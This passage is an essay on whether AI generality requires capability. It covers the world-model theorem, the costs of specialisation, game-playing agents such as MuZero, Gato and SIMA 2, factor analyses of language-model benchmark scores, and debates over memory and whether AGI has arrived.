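None of this shows whether breadth in a real agent requires anything else. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it doesn't require a world model, because an agent can look at the world instead of representing it. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that some general agents must have one.

The theorem is about an agent in a world with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and a world model is a good estimate of these probabilities. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

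A goal for this agent can be a sequence of steps, such as "reach the store room, then pick up a drill, then return", or a choice between two such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to some depth, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed half the time, this one must succeed at least 45% of the time. Nothing else about the agent matters, including how it was built or trained.

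The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a hatch with some probability that the experimenter doesn't know, and the agent will pull it 100 times. The experimenter gives the agent a choice of two goals:

- press the red button first, and then have the hatch open at most 50 times;
- press the blue button first, and then have it open more than 50 times.

A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so its first action reveals which one that is. The experimenter then repeats the offer with 51 instead of 50, then 52, and so on. If the lever works 70% of the time, the agent will switch from blue to red at about 70, and the experimenter can conclude that the probability is about 0.7 without anyone pulling the lever or looking inside the agent. Doing the same for every action in every state gives a model of the whole world.

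The agent's choices may be slightly wrong, so the estimate may be too. If p is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7, this gives:

| Depth of goals, n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The last column describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one. If its goals are short, its choices need not reveal much about the world. But at a depth of 1,000 they must reveal the probability to within 0.06, so even a poor performer needs accurate knowledge to manage goals that long.

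It can still know little about rare events. If the hatch opens only once in 1,000 pulls, then at a depth of 100 with δ = 0.1, the estimate of that probability could be off by nearly five times its true value. This fits the view in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) that a world model needs to capture only what matters for its purpose.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents didn't meet the theorem's assumption, because at every depth they failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the world from them, and its average error fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. The method therefore worked on much weaker agents than the theorem covers, but only in a very small world.

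*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that make random choices and to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The recovered model is less accurate for random agents, and the proof for them requires δ to be below 0.5. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. A bet like "the hatch opens at most 10 times in 20" covers 616,666 different sequences of results, but the new proof needs only goals that offer two sequences at a time.

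### The exception for short-sighted agents

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Suppose a perfect agent of this kind wants the hatch open now and pulls the left lever instead of the right. The left lever must be at least as likely to work, but the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.09 and 0.08. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices can't narrow down the probability of any particular result at all.

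This allows for agents that are broad but weak. An agent could meet many kinds of immediate need, for example by moving towards food or away from heat, without any model of what will happen several steps later. If insects are general in the sense the July 2022 thesis requires, they are probably general in this way.

For agents with long-range goals, the result does imply that high generality brings some capability, or at least the knowledge needed for it. An agent that can reach many distant goals must have accurate knowledge of how its world works. That knowledge would in principle be enough to work out a good plan for any other goal in the same world.

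But the theorem assumes part of this connection. Long sequences of steps are usually harder than short ones, so an agent that succeeds at goals 1,000 steps deep is already capable by most standards. The theorem shows what such an agent must know, but it doesn't show that breadth alone makes an agent capable.

An agent can also know how the world works without being skilled at using that knowledge. A beginner who has learned the rules of chess has a perfect model of what each move does to the board, but loses to anyone who can look further ahead. Richens and colleagues claim only that the model is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. They later changed their title from *General agents need world models* to *General agents contain world models*, which describes the result better.

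The theorem also concerns many goals in a single world, which can be tiny. An agent that could reach every possible arrangement of a small sliding puzzle would count as general, even if it could do nothing else. The theorem describes what an already competent agent knows, so it doesn't require the agent to learn anything new.

General-purpose learning seems to require even more knowledge if the agent must adapt to changes in the world as well as pursue new goals. Suppose a machine's fan and warning light always come on together. An agent can predict both without knowing whether the fan's circuit switches on the light or the light's circuit switches on the fan. But if someone cuts the fan's wire, the agent needs to know which causes which to predict whether the light will still come on. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this sort must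 have learned a causal model.

### What generality costs

The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* explains why generality can require more computation and memory. It starts with an agent that keeps its world model, planner and goals separate. This agent can use the same model to plan for a new goal, but it has to plan afresh at every step and store information that its present goal doesn't need.

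A specialist can turn its plans into habits, as Alice did when she memorised the way from her house to the grocery, though these habits may be useless if its goal changes. It can also discard most of its model of the world, keeping only the parts that affect its one goal. This is compatible with the world-model theorem, which applies only to agents that have to serve many goals.

Goldfeder and colleagues add evidence from machine learning that training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. Many large AI models now send different inputs to different specialised parts, which they take as a sign that specialisation works better. They predict that a system that has to handle both protein folding and laundry folding will do worse at proteins than AlphaFold, unless it develops specialised parts. They concede a lot with that exception,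 because a system with specialised parts would still be broad.

They also argue that an agent with limited energy would have almost none for each task if it had to spread that energy over infinitely many. But this assumes that each task needs its own share. Someone who learns to add can do sums that nobody has ever written down, without spending more energy on learning.

The extra effort needed to learn many tasks instead of one depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 10 units of effort to learn, and 8 of those units go to skills that all the tasks share, such as reading instructions. A specialist in one task needs 10 units. A generalist in all ten needs 8 + (10 × 2) = 28 units, while ten specialists would need 100 in total. A specialist is therefore the better choice for a single task, and a generalist for all ten. If the tasks had nothing in common,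 the generalist would also need 100 units and would have no advantage over ten specialists.

Limited resources can also favour generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that an agent with fixed resources should solve all the easy tasks first. Suppose an animal has 10 units of brainpower to divide among tasks that need 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 units, and each solved task is worth one meal. It gets four meals if it starts with the easiest task (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10), but only two if it starts with the hardest (6 + 4 = 10). Whenever it solves a hard task but not an easier one, it could solve the easier one instead and get the same number of meals with brainpower left over.

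On these assumptions, an animal with a small brain does best by being weak but general, and a bigger brain lets it solve every problem up to a higher level of difficulty. Capability then depends on brain size, but an animal can be general with a brain of any size.

But if the task that takes 6 units were worth ten meals, the animal should use its units on that task first, whatever easy tasks it had to give up. Protein folding was such a task, valuable enough to biologists to justify building a system that could do nothing else.

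## Which AI systems have been capable but narrow, or general but weak?

Like AlphaFold, the well-known game-playing programs Deep Blue, from IBM, and AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, from DeepMind, were very strong in a small domain. Each needed less help from its makers than the one before, but no finished copy could play a game outside its training or design.

### From Deep Blue to MuZero

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in May 1997. It learned very little for itself, and its engineers supplied nearly all of its chess knowledge. They programmed the rules and a way of scoring positions that used about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and grandmasters helped to prepare its openings. The machine itself did the searching, at up to 200 million positions a second.

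Nobody knew how to write a good scoring rule for Go, so AlphaGo had to learn one. DeepMind gave it the rules and about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It learned to predict the human's next move, improved by playing against itself, and learned to estimate from a position who would win. It combined these predictions with search. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

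AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and improved by playing itself. MuZero (2019) planned without the rules, using a learned world model that predicted only what it needed to choose a move, such as the likely winner. It roughly matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games.

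| Program | What its makers supplied | What it learned | What one finished copy could play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | rules, scoring of positions, openings | very little | chess |
| AlphaGo | rules, human games | which moves look promising, who is winning | Go |
| AlphaZero | rules | the same, from self-play alone | chess, shogi or Go |
| MuZero | the legal moves in the current position, and the results | the same, plus how the game works | one board game or one Atari game |

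The learning procedure became much more general, but the trained players hardly did, because DeepMind trained a new network for each game. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) distinguishes using one design for every task from using one set of weights for every task, and notes that the best board-game programs did only the first. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right to credit the successors to AlphaGo's methods with mastering Go, chess and Atari, but no single agent mastered all three. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) describes a later example, DreamerV3, which used the same training settings for more than 150 tasks but learned a separate model for each.

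These programs also replaced human knowledge with practice. AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself, which would take a person about 12,000 years at ten games a day. Chollet's formula divides by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, so a program that needs less prior knowledge but far more experience is not necessarily a better learner.

### One learner for several tiny games

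*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that was general but weak. It is a version of AIXI that an ordinary computer can run. It starts with no knowledge of the game it is playing. It receives observations and rewards as strings of 0s and 1s, learns to predict them, and uses its predictions to plan.

To predict the next bit, the agent looks at the most recent ones. If it looks at too few, it will miss patterns, but if it looks at too many, it will rarely see the same situation twice. The agent avoids having to choose by averaging over the possibilities, a method called context-tree weighting. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), another paper on the same agent, gives the rule:

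P = ½ × P(stop) + ½ × P(after 0) × P(after 1)

P is the probability that the agent assigns to all the bits so far. P(stop) is the probability it would assign if it looked no further back. For the other two terms, the agent looks one bit further back and treats the bits that followed a 0 separately from those that followed a 1. It applies the same rule within each group, and so on up to a fixed limit. More complicated patterns therefore start with less weight, as they do in AIXI.

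Suppose the agent has seen 0101010101, preceded by a 1, and can look back by only one bit. Within each group, it estimates the chance of a 1 as (number of 1s + ½) / (number of bits + 1). If it ignores the previous bit, 0s and 1s look equally common, and the whole string has a probability of about 0.0002. If it uses the previous bit, the probability is about 0.06, or 250 times higher. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate that uses the previous bit, and the agent gives a 91.5% chance that the next bit will be 0.

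The agent chooses each action by simulating a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures, because there are too many to check them all. Its version of Pac-Man has four actions and 65,536 possible observations, so the next four moves could go in about 5 × 10²¹ ways, even ignoring the rewards. In each sample, the agent picks an action and draws the result from its own predictions, repeating this for a fixed number of moves. Later samples favour actions that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried. After the last sample, it takes the action with the best average reward.

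With enough practice and search, this one algorithm came close to the best possible play in eight small games. Five of them show how much the requirements varied:

| Game | Moves of practice | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Finding one corner of a 4 × 4 grid, without seeing its own position | 25,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| Listening for a tiger behind one of two doors, then opening the other | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
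| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds |

Half a million moves of tic-tac-toe is roughly 100,000 games. The person in Ruthenis's example, who hears the rules and then beats a random opponent, has a big advantage, since nobody told the agent the rules or even that it was playing on a board. But the agent still learned a very easy game very slowly.

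Planning mattered most in a harder version of the tiger game. The agent started in a chair, could hear the tiger only while seated, and had to stand up before opening a door. Its average reward per move was 3.97 with the full search and -0.97 with a simpler search that compared only its first moves. The two searches did about equally well in most of the other games. Veness and colleagues suggest that these games depended more on an accurate model than on planning.

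The Pac-Man game was the largest test. The agent could sense only nearby walls, the smell of food, and any food or ghosts in a straight line from it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in view, perhaps because its memory was short. It could look back at most 96 bits, and each turn used 26, so it remembered fewer than four turns.

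That memory also shows why the method stopped scaling. One screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game can hold 16,384 bits, about 170 times the agent's limit. Filling a larger tree of contexts would take far more practice, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound. They proved that similar agents eventually approach the best possible average reward in a broad class of environments, but the proof sets no limit on how long this will take.

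The agent's exploration was also cruder than AIXI's. AIXI investigates something whenever the expected benefit is large enough. MC-AIXI-CTW looked only 2 to 12 moves ahead, so it often could not foresee the benefit, and its makers had it act at random for much of its early practice. They also chose its memory, planning distance and amount of random play separately for each game, so they did some of the adapting to new games themselves.

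Even so, the agent is close to the case that was missing among people and animals, a learner that can take on several kinds of task but solve only easy problems. A trained copy of AlphaZero can solve hard problems, but only of one kind. Together they are good evidence that a machine can have capability without general-purpose learning, or some general-purpose learning without much capability.

### Gato

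Gato, which Reed and colleagues built at DeepMind, had a breadth that MC-AIXI-CTW lacked. A single network with a single set of weights could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. It represented words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements as one sequence of numbers, and learned to predict what came next. For the control tasks, the training data came mostly from specialist programs that had already learned them. Gato therefore imitated hundreds of specialists instead of learning the tasks by trial and error.

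Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's level. It reached at least 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The total of 604 overstates Gato's breadth, because 254 of the tasks took place in the same simulated 3D world. But even with similar tasks grouped together, Gato covered a far wider range than any trained copy of MuZero.

Gato's breadth seems to have reduced its capability. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. A network of about the same size, trained only on Atari, did so on 44 of 51. This supports Goldfeder and colleagues' point that tasks compete for a network's capacity. Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato might do better, but had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

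Tasks that Gato had never seen were a harder test. Ideally it would have learned them from a few demonstrations in its input, but the input was too short to hold enough of them. Reed and colleagues instead retrained a smaller version on demonstrations of four new tasks and compared it with networks that had received less training beforehand, or none. For balancing a pole on a cart and assembling an object with a simulated robot arm, the broadest earlier training helped most. For collecting apples in a 3D maze, earlier training in the same 3D world was enough. For Atari boxing, the network with no earlier training seemed to do best.

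Earlier training helped more when the new task was close to an old one. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers then gave it the task of stacking blue on green. After retraining that included 500 demonstrations, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's breadth could speed up later learning, but it had to be retrained to learn and couldn't do so while performing tasks.

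### Copying the most similar example

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *REGENT*, tested a far simpler way to handle a new task. Their "Retrieve and Play" agent has a store of expert demonstrations from the new task, which record what the expert saw and did at each moment. At every step, the agent uses a nearest-neighbour method to find the stored situation most like its present one, then copies the expert's action. The agent has no goal, plan or world model, and is in effect a working version of the lookup table that Chollet warns about.

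The researchers compared it with a Gato-style network on five robot-arm tasks and three Atari games that the network had not been trained on. They averaged the scores over several amounts of demonstration data, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gato-style network | 0.02 |
| The same network, retrained on the demonstrations | 0.03 |
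| The same network, with similar examples in its input | 0.17 |
| Retrieve and Play | 0.47 |
| REGENT | 0.60 |

Copying did about 16 times better than retraining the whole network on the same demonstrations. Breadth and quick adaptation were therefore almost completely separate in these systems. The Gato-style network had practised well over a hundred tasks but gained little from new examples. Retrieve and Play could use examples as soon as it received them, though it could do nothing before then.

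REGENT, the researchers' main system, adds a neural network that learns from many tasks how to use retrieved examples. It gives the copied action a weight of e^(−10d), where d is the distance to the nearest stored situation on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network's output gets the remaining weight. The copied action therefore gets full weight for an exact match, 37% at a distance of 0.1, and less than 1% at 0.5. When the researchers removed the copying, REGENT did no better than random play on unseen tasks, so its network had not learned to handle them alone.

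An expert had already solved each task, and the agent only had to recognise when the solution applied, so this doesn't show that general learning is easy. An agent copying from its own early attempts would repeat its mistakes. Results also varied widely between games. Retrieve and Play reached 0.82 on Ms. Pac-Man but only about 0.05 on Alien. All the methods had trouble with two much longer Atari games, which the averages exclude. Small errors add up over a long game and can take the agent into situations unlike any it has stored.

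### Newer agents in unfamiliar games

More recent agents train on more varied data and often build on a large language or vision model. *NitroGen* (2026) describes one that learned from 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, it succeeded up to 52% more often than models trained from scratch. This gain is relative, and could mean a rise in success rate from 20% to about 30%, so the figure shows that the earlier training helped but not how well the agent played.

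*Game-TARS* (2025) reports that an agent performed at roughly human level or better on most of a set of unfamiliar browser games. But the scores are the best of at least five runs, so they show what the agent can sometimes do. An agent that succeeds on 20% of its attempts has about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

*GameWAM* (2026) describes an agent that trained on Minecraft and then played a similar game, VoxeLibre, with no further training. It chopped down a tree in 85% of 20 attempts but killed a cow in only 10%. Both games have worlds made of blocks and share many basic actions, and the paper presents the test as a diagnostic rather than proof of wide transfer.

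The most informative of these studies is *SIMA 2*, by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025). SIMA 2 is a version of the company's Gemini model that sees a game's screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team trained it in ten virtual worlds and tested it in others, including Minecraft and a Viking survival game called ASKA. It completed tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, compared with two for its predecessor.

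Despite their breadth, two Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded at only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training worlds. The extra training weakened other skills, and SIMA 2 scored about 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on mathematics and 20% lower on science questions. SIMA Team call these losses minor, but losing a fifth of the score on science questions seems substantial.

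People who played video games but were new to Minecraft and ASKA succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. The 19% isn't comparable with SIMA 2's success in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories, because the agent had 15 versions of each task and a category apparently counted if it succeeded at any of them. SIMA Team also warn against reading too much into comparisons with people, who more often failed by running out of time, while the agent more often failed by exploring badly.

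SIMA 2 could also improve at ASKA through its own experience, although it learned during retraining rather than while it played. A Gemini model scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, and the team trained the agent on the results. After several rounds, its scores on a fixed set of tasks rose above 50, the threshold for success, and approached those of recorded human play.

Gato and SIMA 2 were weak in unfamiliar games partly because their breadth came from training on tasks that other people had collected. On a new task, they had only what carried over from the old ones. MC-AIXI-CTW did learn as it went, but it had a tiny memory and needed an enormous amount of practice. None of these limits follows from generality itself, and people have them to a much lesser degree. SIMA Team had to use only people's first attempts for the comparison because, within two or three tasks, players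 had learned how the game worked and were no longer beginners.

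## Are today's language models general, capable, or both?

A trained copy of AlphaZero played one board game superbly, while Gato performed hundreds of tasks, many of them poorly. The large language models of 2026 are broader than Gato and far more capable. The same model can redraft a contract, find a bug in a program and explain a blood test. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has also produced machine-verifiable mathematical proofs. People still disagree about how consistent this competence is across tasks, and about whether a model that retains nothing from one conversation to the next can be a general learner.

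### One factor behind many scores

A language model that scores higher than others on one test usually scores higher on other tests too. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 models on 12 tests, from school arithmetic to medical knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, while 0.45 to 0.50 is typical for people. A single general factor explained 66% of the variation in scores.

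Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower factors as well, but found only one, which combined specialised knowledge with reading. They suggest that the correlations are so high partly because the tests are long and models don't get tired. The average correlation was 0.63 on the six shortest tests. None of the tests covered spatial reasoning, so a wider set might have lowered the average correlation further.

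Studies of newer models also find a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the same company's scores. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected scores from developers' reports and outside evaluations.

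| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

Some of Zhu's 96 "models" are the same model with different reasoning settings. Epoch AI got a lower figure, about half the variation, from the data behind its index of 39 benchmarks.

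There is much less agreement about factors beyond the first. Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and completing long tasks, but relatively bad at video and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic's Claude family. Zhu's planned analysis found no second factor. Zhu also notes that earlier teams had found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60, and that the count depends partly on the rule for deciding when to stop extracting factors.

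Krakauer thinks the general factor may be weakening. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. He attributes the change to models that specialise in long chains of reasoning. But the later group contained only four models, and with four models and four tests, the first component would typically explain about 60% of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer calls his results provisional, and Zhu's larger and more recent sample doesn't show the same drop.

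### Why the scores rise together

A single strong factor need not mean that models have a single underlying ability. Suppose that skill at law and skill at coding are unrelated among models released in the same year, and that scores for each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Developers work on both, so the average score for each rises by 10 points a year. If a researcher pools five years of releases, the two skills will correlate at about 0.89 because later models are better at both.

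Epoch AI gives a similar warning, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score the part predicted by the model's release date. The first factor's share then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. (These are shares of the variation the tests have in common, so they differ from the 79% in the table.) The fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. As Zhu points out, removing the effect of time also removes real progress, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

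Scale could have a similar effect, because a bigger network can store more about both law and chemistry even if the two have nothing else in common. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters. Models also learn from much the same internet text, and Krakauer adds that developers aim for high scores on the same well-known tests.

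Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Test scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and long tasks without its models also becoming exceptional at mathematics.

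The difference matters for general-purpose learning because a model whose breadth comes from one deep ability should also handle tasks its developers never considered. If they trained each ability separately, the model's breadth doesn't help us predict how it will do on other tasks. Epoch AI suggests testing whether the general factor predicts how models do on something truly unusual. This is hard because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test, but developers may by now have trained their models on similar games.

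Zhu ran a more modest version of this test, leaving out one benchmark at a time and trying to predict models' scores on it from their scores on the others. For four benchmarks modelled on paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores predicted 77% of the variation, and a combination of three factors predicted 81%. A single number therefore accounts for most of the differences between language models on familiar kinds of test.

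Such studies include only language models. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index and still be very capable in its own domain. Adding programs such as AlphaFold would weaken the correlations.

Correlations between test scores don't show how even any one model's abilities are, just as the g factor doesn't show this for a person. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on history, and 10, 20 and 30 on spatial puzzles. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the variation in scores, but each model is 50 points worse at puzzles than at history. Factor analysis can't detect this gap because it removes each test's average before comparing the models. If every model scored zero on a third test, there would be no variation to analyse, so the results wouldn't show that weakness either.

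### Ten abilities and a zero

To judge how even a model's abilities are, an evaluator has to score them on a common scale. *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as the reference point. Hendrycks and his co-authors scored models in ten areas taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test correlations. They described tasks for each area, many adapted from tests for people, and gave each area up to 10 points. Anyone can grade a model by hand and can use new questions that test the same skill.

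| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability can earn at most 10 points, so the total measures breadth up to the level of an educated adult. Mathematical ability far beyond that level would add no points. Even by this standard, GPT-5's profile was very uneven. It earned full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, which was tested with tasks such as recalling an address the user had mentioned earlier that day. It also earned no points for avoiding invented facts, which is part of memory retrieval.

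Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every ability the same weight, because he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new can be generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. GPT-5 would score 63% if the total ignored memory storage, but 32% if memory storage counted for half. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the ordinary average with a measure that accounts for coherence across the abilities. The method of averaging can change the result greatly. The geometric mean, for example, would give GPT-5 zero, because it multiplies the ten scores and one of them is zero.

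Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that a total score can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Their use of a simple sum is therefore a little odd, since high scores in some areas can make up for a very low score in another.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes a different limitation of this definition: a system can qualify as broad by covering many domains, without showing that it can transfer its skills to new conditions. The reasoning tasks involve unfamiliar problems, but they account for only a tenth of the total.

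No one appears to have repeated the scoring for the models of 2026. The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the original scores.

### Is the newest generation still jagged?

Researchers call a profile like GPT-5's "jagged" because the model is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. Weak areas can improve quickly. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the reasoning score rose from 0 points to 7 and the hearing score from 0 to 6, so an old list of silly mistakes is poor evidence of a current model's weaknesses.

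Huxiu gives a more recent example from 2026, in which an AI system running a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved requests for leave without question, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. These mistakes contrast sharply with machine-checked proofs, since most adults know that rent has to be paid. But many shops run by people also lose money in their first months, and running a business requires a long series of decisions, any of which can go wrong. The example shows that current systems can still fail at ordinary judgement, but a single shop is too little evidence to tell how often they do.

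The same article reports that Astra invented a notation for an unfamiliar game, then discarded it as soon as that task was over. A person who had devised a good shorthand for one puzzle would probably try it on the next. Astra may have been unable to do so only because the test gave it no access to its old notes. Either way, Astra lacked lasting learning, the area in which GPT-5 scored zero.

### What a deployed model keeps

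Suppose you invent a card game and explain it to a language model, with three sample hands. The model can start playing immediately, and if you correct a mistake, it will usually play better on the next hand. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, do not change. It can play the game because your rules and corrections are part of the text it processes each time it responds. A new conversation does not include that text, so you would have to explain the game again.

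Researchers call this in-context learning. A developer can make its results last longer by adding software that saves notes and puts them back into the input later, or by retraining the model.

| Form of adaptation | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | the text in the model's input | until the conversation ends or the text drops out |
| Saved notes | files outside the model | as long as the software keeps them and finds the right ones |
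| Retraining | the model's weights | until later training overwrites it |

Hendrycks and his co-authors call long inputs and document search "contortions" that hide a missing ability, a memory that grows with experience. A model can hold a whole software project in its input, but this is slow and expensive, and they argue that it won't work for tasks that build up weeks of material. Document search helps a model find facts, but they don't regard it as a substitute for that kind of memory.

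Notes are more useful than this implies. An assistant that reliably looks up a client's preferences may serve the client as well as one that remembers them. But notes work best for things that can be put into words, such as a client's preference for prices in euros. They are much less useful for recognising a faulty weld, a skill that an inspector learns from thousands of examples and may be unable to describe.

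Retraining can produce skills like that, but it happens in batches, under the developer's control, and can damage skills the model already has, as happened when SIMA 2 was trained on games. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a middle course, an adapter that keeps adjusting the model as it gains experience. An adapter is a small set of weights added to the model while its original weights stay unchanged. LoRA, a common method, takes a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and adds the product of two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

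Frequent updates take less computation with a small adapter, but the system still needs a way to select what is worth learning. A model that learned from every conversation would also learn its users' mistakes, and its developer would have to keep checking that it still behaved as intended. A model that serves many people would need a separate adapter for each of them, or a way to keep one person's private information out of another's answers.

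In-context learning meets the standard for general-purpose learning, as long as the standard doesn't require what is learned to last. A model that works out an unfamiliar game from its own moves, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3, is using past observations to become competent in a situation it wasn't prepared for. Continual learning would also require the model to keep the skill after the game ended.

### Is a language model like an amnesiac?

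*A Definition of AGI* compares models' inability to retain anything new to amnesia. Like H.M., the patient who lost most of his ability to form lasting memories, a language model with fixed weights has a large store of old knowledge and reasons well about the material it is given, but it retains nothing once that material is gone.

The comparison with H.M. understates what models can do. A model can work with hundreds of pages of recent material and quote accurately from the first of them, so its memory within a long session may be better than a healthy person's. It can also read a long file of its own notes in seconds. H.M. could have kept a diary, but he would have had to read it at human speed.

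In another respect, the comparison with H.M. makes models look better than they are. He could still learn a motor skill through practice and keep it, whereas a model with fixed weights and no notes would be no better on the thousandth day than on the first.

GPT-5 also did worse than H.M. at one kind of learning that needs no lasting memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors gave it no credit for inferring unstated rules from feedback, as in the card-sorting test that H.M. completed. Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that newer models have largely overcome this weakness, so the comparison to amnesia fits them better than it fit GPT-5.

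H.M.'s condition also resulted from an injury, whereas developers choose to keep a model's weights fixed between retrainings. Each retraining gives the model new knowledge, which no treatment could have done for H.M. But developers select the training material, which may include nothing from the model's own work, so a retrained model may know more without remembering anything it did.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

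In 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that by reasonable standards artificial general intelligence already exists. They use a common definition of it, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They say that general intelligence has no sharp threshold, and that we recognise it in other people from their behaviour alone. It would therefore be unfair, they argue, to demand more of machines, especially as current models meet stricter standards than we apply to any one person. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' website Daily Nous, quotes their argument at length.

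They also reject several supposed requirements for intelligence. They think it doesn't require goals of one's own, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke unprompted. They also think it doesn't require much use of a body, and give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't show that something is intelligent. In principle, a vast lookup table could hold a suitable reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks we are right to trust behaviour more in people, because we know they produce it in roughly the way we do. The table would have enormous breadth but no ability to learn. In practice, a table that size couldn't exist, and any table that could be built would fail at a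 new game its makers had not foreseen. Good performance on unfamiliar games is therefore better evidence that a system isn't a lookup table than a high score on an exam.

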